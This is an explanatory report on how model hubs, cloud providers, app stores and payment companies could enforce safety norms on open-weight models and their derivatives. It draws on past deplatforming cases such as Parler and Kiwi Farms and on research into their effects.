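# Enforcing Safety Norms on Open-Weight Models Through Clouds, Model Hubs and App Stores

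## The companies between a model's release and its use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers commonly train these models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter that behaviour, and the developer cannot reverse the change. People who share or sell altered models still rely on other companies to host the files and provide computers to run them. If they want paying customers, they will probably also need an app store and a payment company.

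A company that supplies such services to others is an infrastructure provider. When many users depend on one provider, it becomes a possible enforcement point, a place in the supply chain where someone can apply a rule to all of them. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) call Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The strongest measure is usually called deplatforming, in which a provider withdraws its service from a person, site, app or model because of what they do or carry.

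### Weights, derivatives and copies

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that a program combines with the user's request to compute an answer. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also include their training data and code, and from closed models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Fully open releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing data matters little for enforcement, since the weights are enough to run or change a model.

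Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The laboratories that make closed models may also have stronger unreleased models.

A derivative is a model made by altering an open-weight model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which changes the model's weights; a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its discharge letters. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that the user loads together with the base model, whose own weights stay the same. LoRA, the common type, adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of weights W, so that the model computes with W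 + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Adapters are therefore quick to share, but they work only with their base model.

A repackaged copy is the same model, compressed or converted to another file format to run on ordinary hardware. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. The repackager normally wants the model to behave as before, but the files no longer match the originals.

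A safeguard-stripped model is a derivative whose maker has deliberately removed its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Makers often call such models uncensored. A model hub is a service where users upload, find and download models. On a hub, the hospital's derivative and a safeguard-stripped one both look like ordinary catalogue entries.

An altered model can be altered again. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it, thirteen by quantization and five by fine-tuning. The other 128 all descended from two of the five fine-tuned models, and the tree already spanned five generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or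 more rounds of alteration away from the original.

### Why a developer cannot recall a model

A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can filter requests, correct the model quickly or switch it off. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot do this to copies on other people's machines, because those copies can run without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own download page, publish a safer version or attach stricter terms to the next release, but existing copies will still work. So will their derivatives, most of which (adapters are the exception) include a full set of weights.

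The developer also usually doesn't know who is using its model or for what. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight developers, unlike closed ones, often lack practical ways to monitor what others build, or to detect and remedy problems with it. A developer that learns of a harmful derivative can write to the company that hosts it, but that company would have to do the enforcing.

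### One derivative on its way to a customer

Suppose a company releases Larch, an invented image-editing model, under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. The released model does not produce such images when asked. A modifier in another country then publishes an adapter that lets Larch edit a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear naked. The resulting pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person, including AI-generated ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The modifier needed a computer, perhaps a rented one, and an account on a model hub, but did not have to ask Larch's developer.

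A repackager who has never met the modifier combines the adapter with Larch, compresses the result and uploads it under a new name. The new page may omit any mention of the original licence, so a visitor might never learn that Larch's developer had ruled this use out. Laufer and colleagues found that as models pass from one developer to the next, their licences tend to shift from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the upstream terms, and their documentation gets shorter.

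Some people download a copy of the model and run it at home. After that, no company handles their requests or pictures or can interrupt them. People without the hardware can rent a computer by the hour and install the model themselves, or use hosted inference, where a provider runs the model on its own machines, receives the requests and returns the outputs.

An app maker rents a machine, installs the copy on it and sells a "photo editor" that sends each customer's picture there. The app store examines the app and its description, but the model is on a server that the store does not run. The payment company collects the subscriptions and knows the app maker as a seller of photo software, and both it and the store may never have heard of Larch.

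### What each provider can see and withdraw

The table shows the usual position of each kind of provider. Contracts and technical arrangements vary, and some companies can see more than their customers expect.

| Provider | What it can see | What it can withdraw | How narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, documentation, the uploader's account, download counts | A file, a model's page, its place in search results, a demo, an account | One model or one feature of its page; downloaded copies keep working |
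| Local-model registry (a catalogue from which a program on the user's computer fetches models) | Files, names, download counts | A catalogue entry or an account | One model or version; fetched copies keep working |
| Hosted inference | The model, the customer's account, requests and outputs | A model, a customer's access, a single answer | Down to one request |
| Bare compute rental | The customer's account and payments, the machines and hours used, the volume of traffic; usually not the software inside | A machine or an account | A whole machine or customer, harmless work included |
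| Code host | Code, attached files, discussions, the uploader's account | A file, a project, an account | One project; copies elsewhere remain |
| App store | The app's files and description, the developer's account, reviews; usually not a model on a remote server | An update, an app, a developer's account | One app, but seldom one function inside it |
| Payment company | The merchant, its declared business, amounts, refunds and disputes | The ability to take payments | Usually the whole merchant |

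Each row in the table represents a role, and one company can fill several. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face stores model files and displays their documentation. It also lets visitors try models in the browser, offers access to hosted inference and provides graphics processors for Spaces, the small web apps in which users demonstrate models. Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 survey found that GitHub let users upload models but not run them.

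A provider with several roles has gentler options than removing a model. In 2022 a machine-learning researcher uploaded to Hugging Face a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the company's chief executive at first offered to leave the model up if the uploader added warnings and disabled both the browser demo and one-click deployment. That would have put off casual users while keeping the files available to researchers. The staff later decided to block access completely. A payment company has no such middle option for Larch's derivative, because it only enables the merchant to collect money.

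Providers can also put conditions on access. Gating requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or obtain approval before they download a model. On Hugging Face, a model's author decides whether to gate it. According to the company's *Gated datasets* page, users must share their contact information and accept the author's terms to access a gated dataset. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is more demanding, requiring the provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. When a provider restricts something, it can send the affected user a statement of reasons explaining what it restricted, the rule and facts it relied on, and how to contest the decision.

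### Where the rules come from

A provider that wants to act against Larch's derivative needs a rule to act on. The rule may come from law, the developer's licence, the provider's own policy or a voluntary safety standard, and these differ in whom they bind.

Law applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it, but only within a territory. For example, a 2024 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise sharing manipulated sexual images without consent, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report on Hugging Face for the research group AI Forensics. AI safety statutes mostly concern the largest developers. Chae and colleagues note that the risk-disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 computing operations respectively, far more than an amateur uses to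 train an adapter. A model's developer, host and user may also easily be under three different legal systems. Chinese-developed models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), while the company itself is American and French.

A licence sets the terms on which the developer lets others use the model. Some licences include an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues found that of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 85% had a licence but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models. The most common of these, Apache 2.0, grants such broad rights to use, change and redistribute a model that it leaves no room for limits on use. Even a written prohibition may be unenforceable. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts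 are sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link, and that copyright, on which ordinary open-source licences rest, may not cover weights. For a large share of popular models, then, a host has no enforceable restrictions from the developer to apply.

The provider's own policy governs much of what happens between a model's release and its use. It binds customers because they accepted the terms of service, and the provider can make it stricter than any law or licence. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that Hugging Face's policy prohibits generating sexual content without explicit consent. Nine of the eleven model-sharing services in Gorwa and Veale's 2023 survey had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than what people generate with a model or use it for. Gorwa and Veale think such policies are unusually hard to write because a model can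 contain content, such as passages memorised from its training data, and is also a tool with uses its maker never intended.

The bodies that write voluntary safety standards cannot compel anyone to follow them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a risk profile for generative AI in 2024, with categories that include information security and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These categories affect a customer only if a provider adopts them in its own rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is closer to law because following it is one way for developers to meet their documentation duties under the AI Act.

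Larch's derivative is an easy case because its use may be a crime and it violates both the developer's licence and the hub's policy. A derivative of an Apache-licensed model that writes insulting jokes about politicians may violate only the hub's policy. If the hub removes that derivative, it can cite only its own policy to justify the decision, not a statute or the developer's terms.

### The size of the hubs

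Any such rule has to work on a very large collection. Hugging Face held over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, by Bouchaud and Semenzin's figures. The chipmaker Nvidia has since agreed to buy the company, as Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That is a net gain of about 2,500 a day. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 170,000 derivatives by late 2026, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as cited in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

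Hardly anyone uses most of these models. The summer report found that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in users' likes. Of 967,002 repositories that were about six months old or more and at least 300 mebibytes in size, only 66,909 had two or more likes.

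This partly helps an enforcer, because 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories, which a company could review in order of popularity. But download counts are a poor guide to harm. The app maker in the Larch example needs to download the repackaged copy only once, and every customer of the photo editor then uses it without adding to the hub's count.

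## What happened when infrastructure companies cut off websites

Well before model hubs existed, companies that host and protect websites were choosing which customers to serve. Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its servers in 2010, and Microsoft withdrew cloud services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. Between those years, providers cut off a neo-Nazi site, two forums and a social network. Most of these customers found another provider, and researchers have measured what happened to the users of two of them.

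### Amazon and WikiLeaks

In late 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, was releasing a collection of more than 250,000 US diplomatic cables. It rented servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. On 1 December WikiLeaks announced on Twitter that Amazon had "ousted" it. Amazon did not give its reasons until the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (2010).

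In its statement, published in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), the company denied that it had removed WikiLeaks because of a government inquiry or the attacks on the site. It said that AWS did not screen customers in advance but that WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service. The clause it cited, also quoted in Memex 1.1's *Amazon*, required customers to control the rights to their content and ensure that its use caused no injury. Read literally, the clause would also bar a newspaper from publishing leaked documents on an AWS server.

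Senator Joe Lieberman had issued a statement attacking AWS for hosting the cables (Schwartz, *Amazon Responds to WikiLeaks Reports*, 2010). WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying in its explanation for the removal (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010), and outsiders could not tell from Amazon's statement who was right. The removal hardly interrupted publication, since exchange4media's *International* (2010) reported by 4 December that WikiLeaks had already moved to another server.

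### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Cloudflare mostly protects websites that other companies host. Its network sits between a site and its visitors, passing on genuine requests and absorbing distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In these attacks, many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. A site with determined enemies may not be able to stay online without this protection.

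In August 2017, after a far-right rally in Virginia, several companies dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service* reports that the web company GoDaddy gave it 24 hours to find another provider. Google also refused the site as a customer, and then Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, ended its protection. He wrote in an email to staff, quoted in Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*, that he had woken up in a bad mood and that no one should have such power.

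The public explanation was calmer but barely more grounded in rules. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince cited the company's right to terminate customers "at our sole discretion". He wrote that the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology tipped the decision. He also worried about due process, meaning that people should be able to know a system's rules before taking part in it. Some of the first demands to drop Daily Stormer had come from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could attack the site. Morris (2017) reported in *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation* that the foundation, a digital rights group, called the removals a dangerous precedent.

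Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum where a gunman had apparently posted a manifesto just before an attack that killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince announced that service would end at midnight. He described the forum as "lawless by design" but conceded that it might not have broken the letter of the law. He also expected it to return, as the Daily Stormer had. That site came back quickly through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and it was boasting of more readers than ever.

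By 2022 Cloudflare had decided that it should not have this power over its security services. On 31 August, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared those services to a telephone line, which a phone company doesn't cut off when a customer says hateful things. Cloudflare kept a stricter policy for content it hosted itself. Prince and Starzak also reported that after both earlier terminations, authoritarian governments made far more attempts to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justifications back to it. They gave no figures, but the company had little reason to invent a harmful effect of its own decisions.

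Kiwi Farms was a forum whose members collected personal details about people, often transgender or disabled people, and harassed them. Some targets had killed themselves. In August 2022 a member sent police a false report that led armed officers to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian transgender activist and streamer. On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign to get Cloudflare and other companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare blocked it on 3 September, abandoning its new policy after three days.

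Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) cited an "immediate threat to human life" as the reason for blocking the forum. The company had reported posts to law enforcement agencies in several countries, but they were not acting fast enough to address the danger. Cloudflare denied that the pressure campaign against the forum was the direct reason for its decision. Yet by its own account, the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive, so the pressure had helped create the emergency. The company asked others not to treat the decision as a precedent and regretted that no fast legal procedure existed for such cases.

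Other providers followed within days. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, took on Kiwi Farms and dropped it on 5 September. Its replacement, DiamWall, dropped the forum ten days later. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes a rare change of mind by Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web sites. In May 2023, Harica gave Kiwi Farms three days to find another issuer. Its support staff then received threats, along with one polite message pointing out that only two organisations issued such certificates. The next day, Harica postponed the revocation to wait for further police investigation. This informal appeal worked because Harica accepted that the forum had almost nowhere else to go.

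### Parler and the court's refusal to restore it

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had about 2.3 million daily users in early 2021 and removed as few posts as it could. After supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, three companies acted within four days. Google suspended Parler's app from its store on 8 January. Apple gave Parler a day to submit a plan for moderating posts and then removed the app as well. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day.

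AWS could invoke its acceptable use policy, which forbade illegal, harmful or offensive content, including anything "otherwise objectionable". AWS said it had warned Parler about violent posts for weeks. Parler admitted it had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a surge of new users.

On 11 January Parler asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would make AWS restore the service while the lawsuit went on. To get one, a company must normally show that it will probably win the lawsuit and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest both favour the order. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard both sides on 14 January and refused the request a week later, in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*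 (2021).

Parler based its contract claim on a clause that let either side end the contract if the other committed a serious breach and did not fix it within 30 days of notice. But the next clause allowed AWS to end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend service, and another section allowed suspension for any breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its network broke AWS's policy. Judge Rothstein therefore concluded that Parler would probably lose the claim.

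Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to weaken a competitor, since Twitter carried similar posts and stayed online. The judge found no evidence of an agreement, and AWS did not host Twitter's main service. She also did not accept that the public interest required AWS to carry violent posts so soon after the riot. She did not decide whether Parler would suffer irreparable harm, though Parler had conceded that money could compensate for much of its loss.

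Her ruling shows how much power an immediate-suspension clause gives a provider whose customer admits a breach. It does not settle whether AWS treated Parler fairly, because it was an early decision that left the underlying claims undecided. Freedom of speech was not at issue, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies.

*Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that on the day of the ruling Parler had only a bare-bones page, supported by a Russian-owned service. Parler later relaunched on another host. Apple readmitted the app that spring, after Parler strengthened its moderation. Apple had at least told Parler what kind of change it wanted, while a customer cut off at midnight has no conditions it can meet to restore service.

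### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In the most recent case, the customer was part of a state. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

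Microsoft reached this decision by reviewing its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without reading the customer's files, its president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Reviewers found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including records of storage use in the Netherlands. The decision enforced Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The sanction was also narrower than those against the websites, covering only particular subscriptions and leaving other work for Israel in place.

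Microsoft told Israeli officials of the breach in the week before the announcement, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. But the unit had much longer to prepare. *The Guardian*'s follow-up, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, indicated that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. CBS News reported that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had answered *The Guardian*'s questions about this.

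Microsoft's staff had also put pressure on the company. A dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over its role in the war, according to The New Arab. In Lawfare's analysis, the case showed that a private company could use a "kill switch" to limit a government's surveillance programme. Microsoft probably acted too late to deprive the unit of its recordings.

### The cases compared

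In the table, "none known" means that the statements, court papers and news reports on the case mention none.

| Case | Who decided | Rule invoked | Notice | Appeal | Outside pressure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon | Customers must control rights to content and cause no injury | None known | None known | A senator's criticism | On another server within days |
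| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Cloudflare's chief executive | The company's sole discretion | None known from Cloudflare; 24 hours from GoDaddy | None known | Anger after a far-right rally; hackers' demands | Back through a competitor |
| 8chan, 2019 | Cloudflare | "Lawless by design" | Hours | None known | A mass shooting | Reappeared elsewhere |
| Parler's app, 2021 | Apple and Google | Store rules on moderating posts | A day from Apple | Apple reviewed the app again | The Capitol riot | Apple readmitted it within months |
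| Parler's hosting, 2021 | AWS | Acceptable use policy | An email the day before | A lawsuit; the judge refused to restore service | The Capitol riot | Relaunched on another host after about six weeks |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Cloudflare, then others | An emergency exception to Cloudflare's own policy | None known from Cloudflare | None known at Cloudflare; a plea to Harica succeeded | A Twitter campaign | Two outages of about a week, then back online |
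| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Several days before the announcement | None known | Press reports; staff protests | Data apparently already moved |

Every decision followed a public crisis or a damaging news report. The providers gave most of their reasons afterward, in blog posts and public statements.

### What the cut-off did to Kiwi Farms

Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so they could compare its activity before and after the companies acted. Their data run to the end of 2022 and include about 10.1 million posts from Kiwi Farms and 4.6 million from its main competitor, where displaced users might have gone. They added 525,000 messages from Telegram channels linked to Kiwi Farms. For visits to the forum's six main web addresses, they used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. They tested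 Similarweb's method against 19 million traffic records they had collected themselves, and the results correlated closely (0.83).

Cloudflare's withdrawal had little effect on its own. Posting fell by about 20%, but the forum remained available at another address protected by DDoS-Guard. Publicity also drew curious visitors. Worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and visits rose by about half. Activity collapsed only after DDoS-Guard and others also withdrew, and by 18 September every address was down.

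The forum returned on 27 September. It went offline again on 23 October, when Zayo, one of about fifteen networks that form the internet's backbone, refused to carry its traffic. It was back a week later. In all, a campaign involving many companies over several months kept the forum completely offline for about fifteen days.

During the outages, users moved to Telegram. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had carried before the campaign. When the forum came back, users quickly returned. The competitor's activity did not change significantly. The campaign's supporters lost interest sooner than the forum's operator did. Their tweets peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August and had almost stopped about two weeks after DDoS-Guard acted.

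To measure the lasting effect, the researchers compared daily activity from July to early September with daily activity from then until the end of December. They used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a later day is busier) − P(an earlier day is busier)

Here P is the probability when one day is drawn at random from each period. A δ of 0 would mean no difference between the periods, and −1 would mean that every later day was quieter than every earlier one. For posts, δ was −0.89, so the earlier day was busier in roughly 19 of 20 pairs. The fifteen silent days contribute to that figure, but posts, active users and visits remained at about half their former levels even after the forum had stabilised.

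Vu and colleagues also report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core users, who had written 80% of the posts. The figure for casual users is easy to misread because someone who lost interest in 2016 counts as having left in 2022. The study counted 57,589 accounts from before the cut-off and 1,571 new ones, which add up to exactly the number that had posted at any time since 2013. The fall in daily activity is a better measure of the companies' effect.

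The disruption also attracted new members. The researchers identified 1,488 newcomers. An automated tool scored their posts about 2 to 2.5 times higher than usual for toxicity and attacks on identity during the first two weeks, but their scores later fell to those of existing members. The researchers could not measure harassment away from the forum. Targets may have suffered much less after the number of posts halved, or the members who remained may have been the ones who did most of the harm.

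Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, followed the public messages of Kiwi Farms' operator and found that the forum was running on its own infrastructure by late 2025. The operator had moved about seven terabytes of data, set up servers in several countries and built his own defence against DDoS attacks. Several backbone networks had blocked the forum, but the operator, who had urged users to complain to them, said they had relented by January 2023. Kiwi Farms stayed online during Cloudflare's worldwide outage on 18 November 2025, when much larger sites failed. Yen still considers the system fragile and doubts that most sites would have the skill or determination to build one.

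### What the removal did to Parler's users

The Kiwi Farms researchers could see people's activity on the forum, on Telegram and at one competitor, but not what else they read. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed individuals across many sites and apps. They used panels of 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States, whom the research company Nielsen paid to let it track their internet use. The "fringe" platforms, which included Gab, Rumble and Telegram, were popular with extreme groups because of their looser moderation.

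Simply comparing activity before and after the removal would have been misleading, because the Capitol riot changed what many Americans were reading. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They picked out people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 and matched them with similar people who had used other fringe platforms but hardly any Parler. They then compared how much each group's behaviour changed between December and the period from 11 January to 25 February, when Parler was down. In their model,

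Y = γP + λT + δPT + ε

Y records whether a person visited a given set of sites on a given day. P is 1 during the shutdown and 0 before it, T is 1 for Parler users and 0 for others, and ε is random variation. The model estimates γ, λ and δ from the data, and δ is the effect of the removal. If the daily chance of visiting other fringe sites had risen by 15 percentage points among Parler users and by 4 among others, the estimate of δ would be 11 points.

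After matching, the comparison covered 400 desktop users and 596 mobile users. The daily chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 on phones. But the chance of visiting other fringe platforms rose by 10.9 points on desktop computers (95% confidence interval of about 6 to 16) and 15.9 on phones (10 to 22). The researchers found no significant change across all fringe platforms combined, including Parler.

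The method assumes that without the shutdown, both groups would have changed by the same amount. They moved in parallel before it, which supports the assumption. But the comparison skips from December to 11 January, and the riot and Twitter's ban on Donald Trump both happened in between. If those events drew Parler users to other fringe sites more than they drew the comparison group, the study would overstate how much of the increase AWS caused. Visit data also reveal little about what people read, and Telegram has many ordinary uses. Even so, the study is good evidence that removing Parler did not make its users give up such platforms.

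The two results are more consistent than they first appear. Kiwi Farms lost half its activity, including half of the activity its targets feared, if posting is any guide. Parler also lost its users when it was removed, but they had similar networks within easy reach. Studies of bans within one platform show a similar pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise earlier ones as finding less harmful material overall but worse behaviour among the users who remained active. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that users banned from Twitter who moved to Gettr, a competing network, stayed active there at higher rates than people who used both.

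### From a forum to a model file

A forum needs a working server every time someone reads or posts, so its host, its protection company and the networks that carry its traffic can interrupt it for every member at any moment. People need a model hub only while they are downloading a file. If a hub deletes the page for Larch's derivative, the imaginary image editor that undresses people in photographs, anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

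Forums also lose value when people leave, because the other members are much of the attraction. Larch's derivative edits a photograph equally well however many people use it. Kiwi Farms' loss of half its activity, the clearest success measured in these cases, is therefore weak evidence about people who already have a model. A hub can still reduce the number of new users by removing the model from search results and taking down the instructions and comments that help beginners. None of the website studies shows how many people this would stop, and the surge of visitors to Kiwi Farms suggests that a well-publicised removal could attract some.

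A model is also easier to restore than a website. Kiwi Farms survived because one stubborn operator rebuilt its systems and moved seven terabytes of data. A compressed model of the size described earlier occupies about four gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much, and anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Researchers have measured how often this happens on model hubs. Users may not even need the same file if another derivative does the same job. If a hub removes one entry and leaves ten near equivalents, users will probably switch to those, as Parler's users moved to other platforms.

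The record of website cutoffs is a much better guide to live services built on models. The app maker who sells Larch's derivative as a photo editor needs a server to process each picture, so withdrawing that server cuts off every customer at once. He could copy the model to another cloud within hours; Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings within days. But he also needs an app listing and a way to collect money, so he is easier to interrupt than the operator of a free forum with a loyal following.

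The lessons about how companies decide apply most directly to model hubs. A hub whose terms allow immediate suspension for any breach could probably defeat a claim like Parler's in an American court if the breach was clear. But a hub could not make its choices the way Cloudflare did, because Prince dropped only three sites in about five years and could agonise over each in public, while Hugging Face gains thousands of models a day. A hub will therefore need written rules and staff who can apply them without asking the chief executive. Cloudflare's experience with authoritarian governments is a reason to make those rules narrow, because a government that wants a model of its critics' speeches taken down can quote whatever reason the hub gave for removing Larch's derivative.

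## Deciding whether a provider should act at all

Before acting against Larch's derivative, a company has to decide whether enforcement is its job. The company did not make the model and does not choose the photographs. Lawyers and activists have argued for years about whether hosting and network companies should police what their customers publish. Most of their arguments also apply to models, though a few lead to different conclusions because a model is also a tool.

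### The case for acting

Several companies earn money from the derivative. The app maker pays a cloud provider for computing by the hour or by the picture, and an app store usually takes a share of the subscription revenue. A hub may earn nothing from a free download, but Gorwa and Veale note that some hubs profit from the models they make available. A company that shares in the income cannot easily claim to be a bystander, especially once someone has told it where the income comes from.

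The misuse is also easy to predict. On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive about the demo apps in its Spaces. Her letter relies on the AI Forensics investigation by Bouchaud and Semenzin. The researchers set up their own Spaces without advertising them for sexual use. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual. More than 80% of those sexual requests, and so well over half of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, nearly always a woman. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These figures come from the researchers' own Spaces on one hub, but they give any company that hosts image editors reason to expect such use.

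Bao Kham Chau and George He base their theory of liability on who controls the technology. They call companies that own large generative models and the machines behind them "landlords of creativity", because customers only rent access. The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) summarises their conclusion that landlords should be liable for most misuse. One reason is that these companies are the "cheapest cost avoiders", a term from the economics of law for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The other is that they owe their customers infrastructure free of defects, much as a landlord owes tenants a habitable flat.

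Chau and He also write that a landlord could reduce its liability by giving unidentified customers only thoroughly tested functions and by keeping records that link each registered customer's requests to the outputs. With those records, it could often shift liability to the customer who asked for an illegal image. Once it knew of a misuse, it would have to prevent it from happening again.

This theory fits open-weight models unevenly. Chau and He have in mind companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, whose customers do not control the weights. Larch's modifier, by contrast, changed the model itself. Chau and He would also impose no liability on a company that releases a model without making money from it, so their reasoning suggests holding liable whoever runs the derivative for paying customers. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that works on AI policy, notes that a provider can monitor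 and control a model that customers reach through its own interface. A hosted-inference firm can do this, and a hub may be able to when it runs a demo on its own machines. Hassan's letter cites Chau and He in arguing that Hugging Face should answer for tools it hosts. The argument is weaker against a hub that only distributes files, and very weak against a company that rents out bare machines and sees neither requests nor outputs.

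Sometimes a provider is the only one who can stop the harm. The legal scholar Jack Balkin explains in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) that governments pressure infrastructure companies instead of individual speakers because speakers may be anonymous, abroad or too numerous, while the companies are easy to find and want to stay in business. People who modify models are just as hard to reach as these speakers. If someone plans to run Larch's derivative at home, the hub is probably the last company that can intervene. By contrast, the photo editor's cloud provider, app store and payment company can all still intervene.

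Staying neutral also has downsides. In 2024, Spamhaus, a group that tracks spam and other online abuse, criticised Cloudflare's hands-off policy. It reported that every domain from one registrar that it had seen on Cloudflare's name servers was associated with phishing, in a months-long campaign. Phishing sites trick people into giving up passwords and money. A company can recognise these sites without making delicate judgements about speech, so it has little reason to keep serving them.

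### The case against acting

Most infrastructure companies can't act narrowly. Protect the Stack, a statement signed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and more than fifty other rights organisations, points out that AWS can cut off only a whole site or account. Domain registrars and hosting companies have shut down entire sites over copyright complaints about one document. If the app maker also sold passport photos from the same cloud account, he would lose both businesses.

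These companies also know little about what they would be judging. In Techdirt's *Content Moderation Beyond Platforms* (2021), Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, argues that a company with no relationship to the speaker or the audience will find it much cheaper to remove content than to analyze it carefully. Even if an engineer at a cloud company found Larch's derivative on a server, they might be unable to tell whether the customer was selling fake nudes or building software to detect them.

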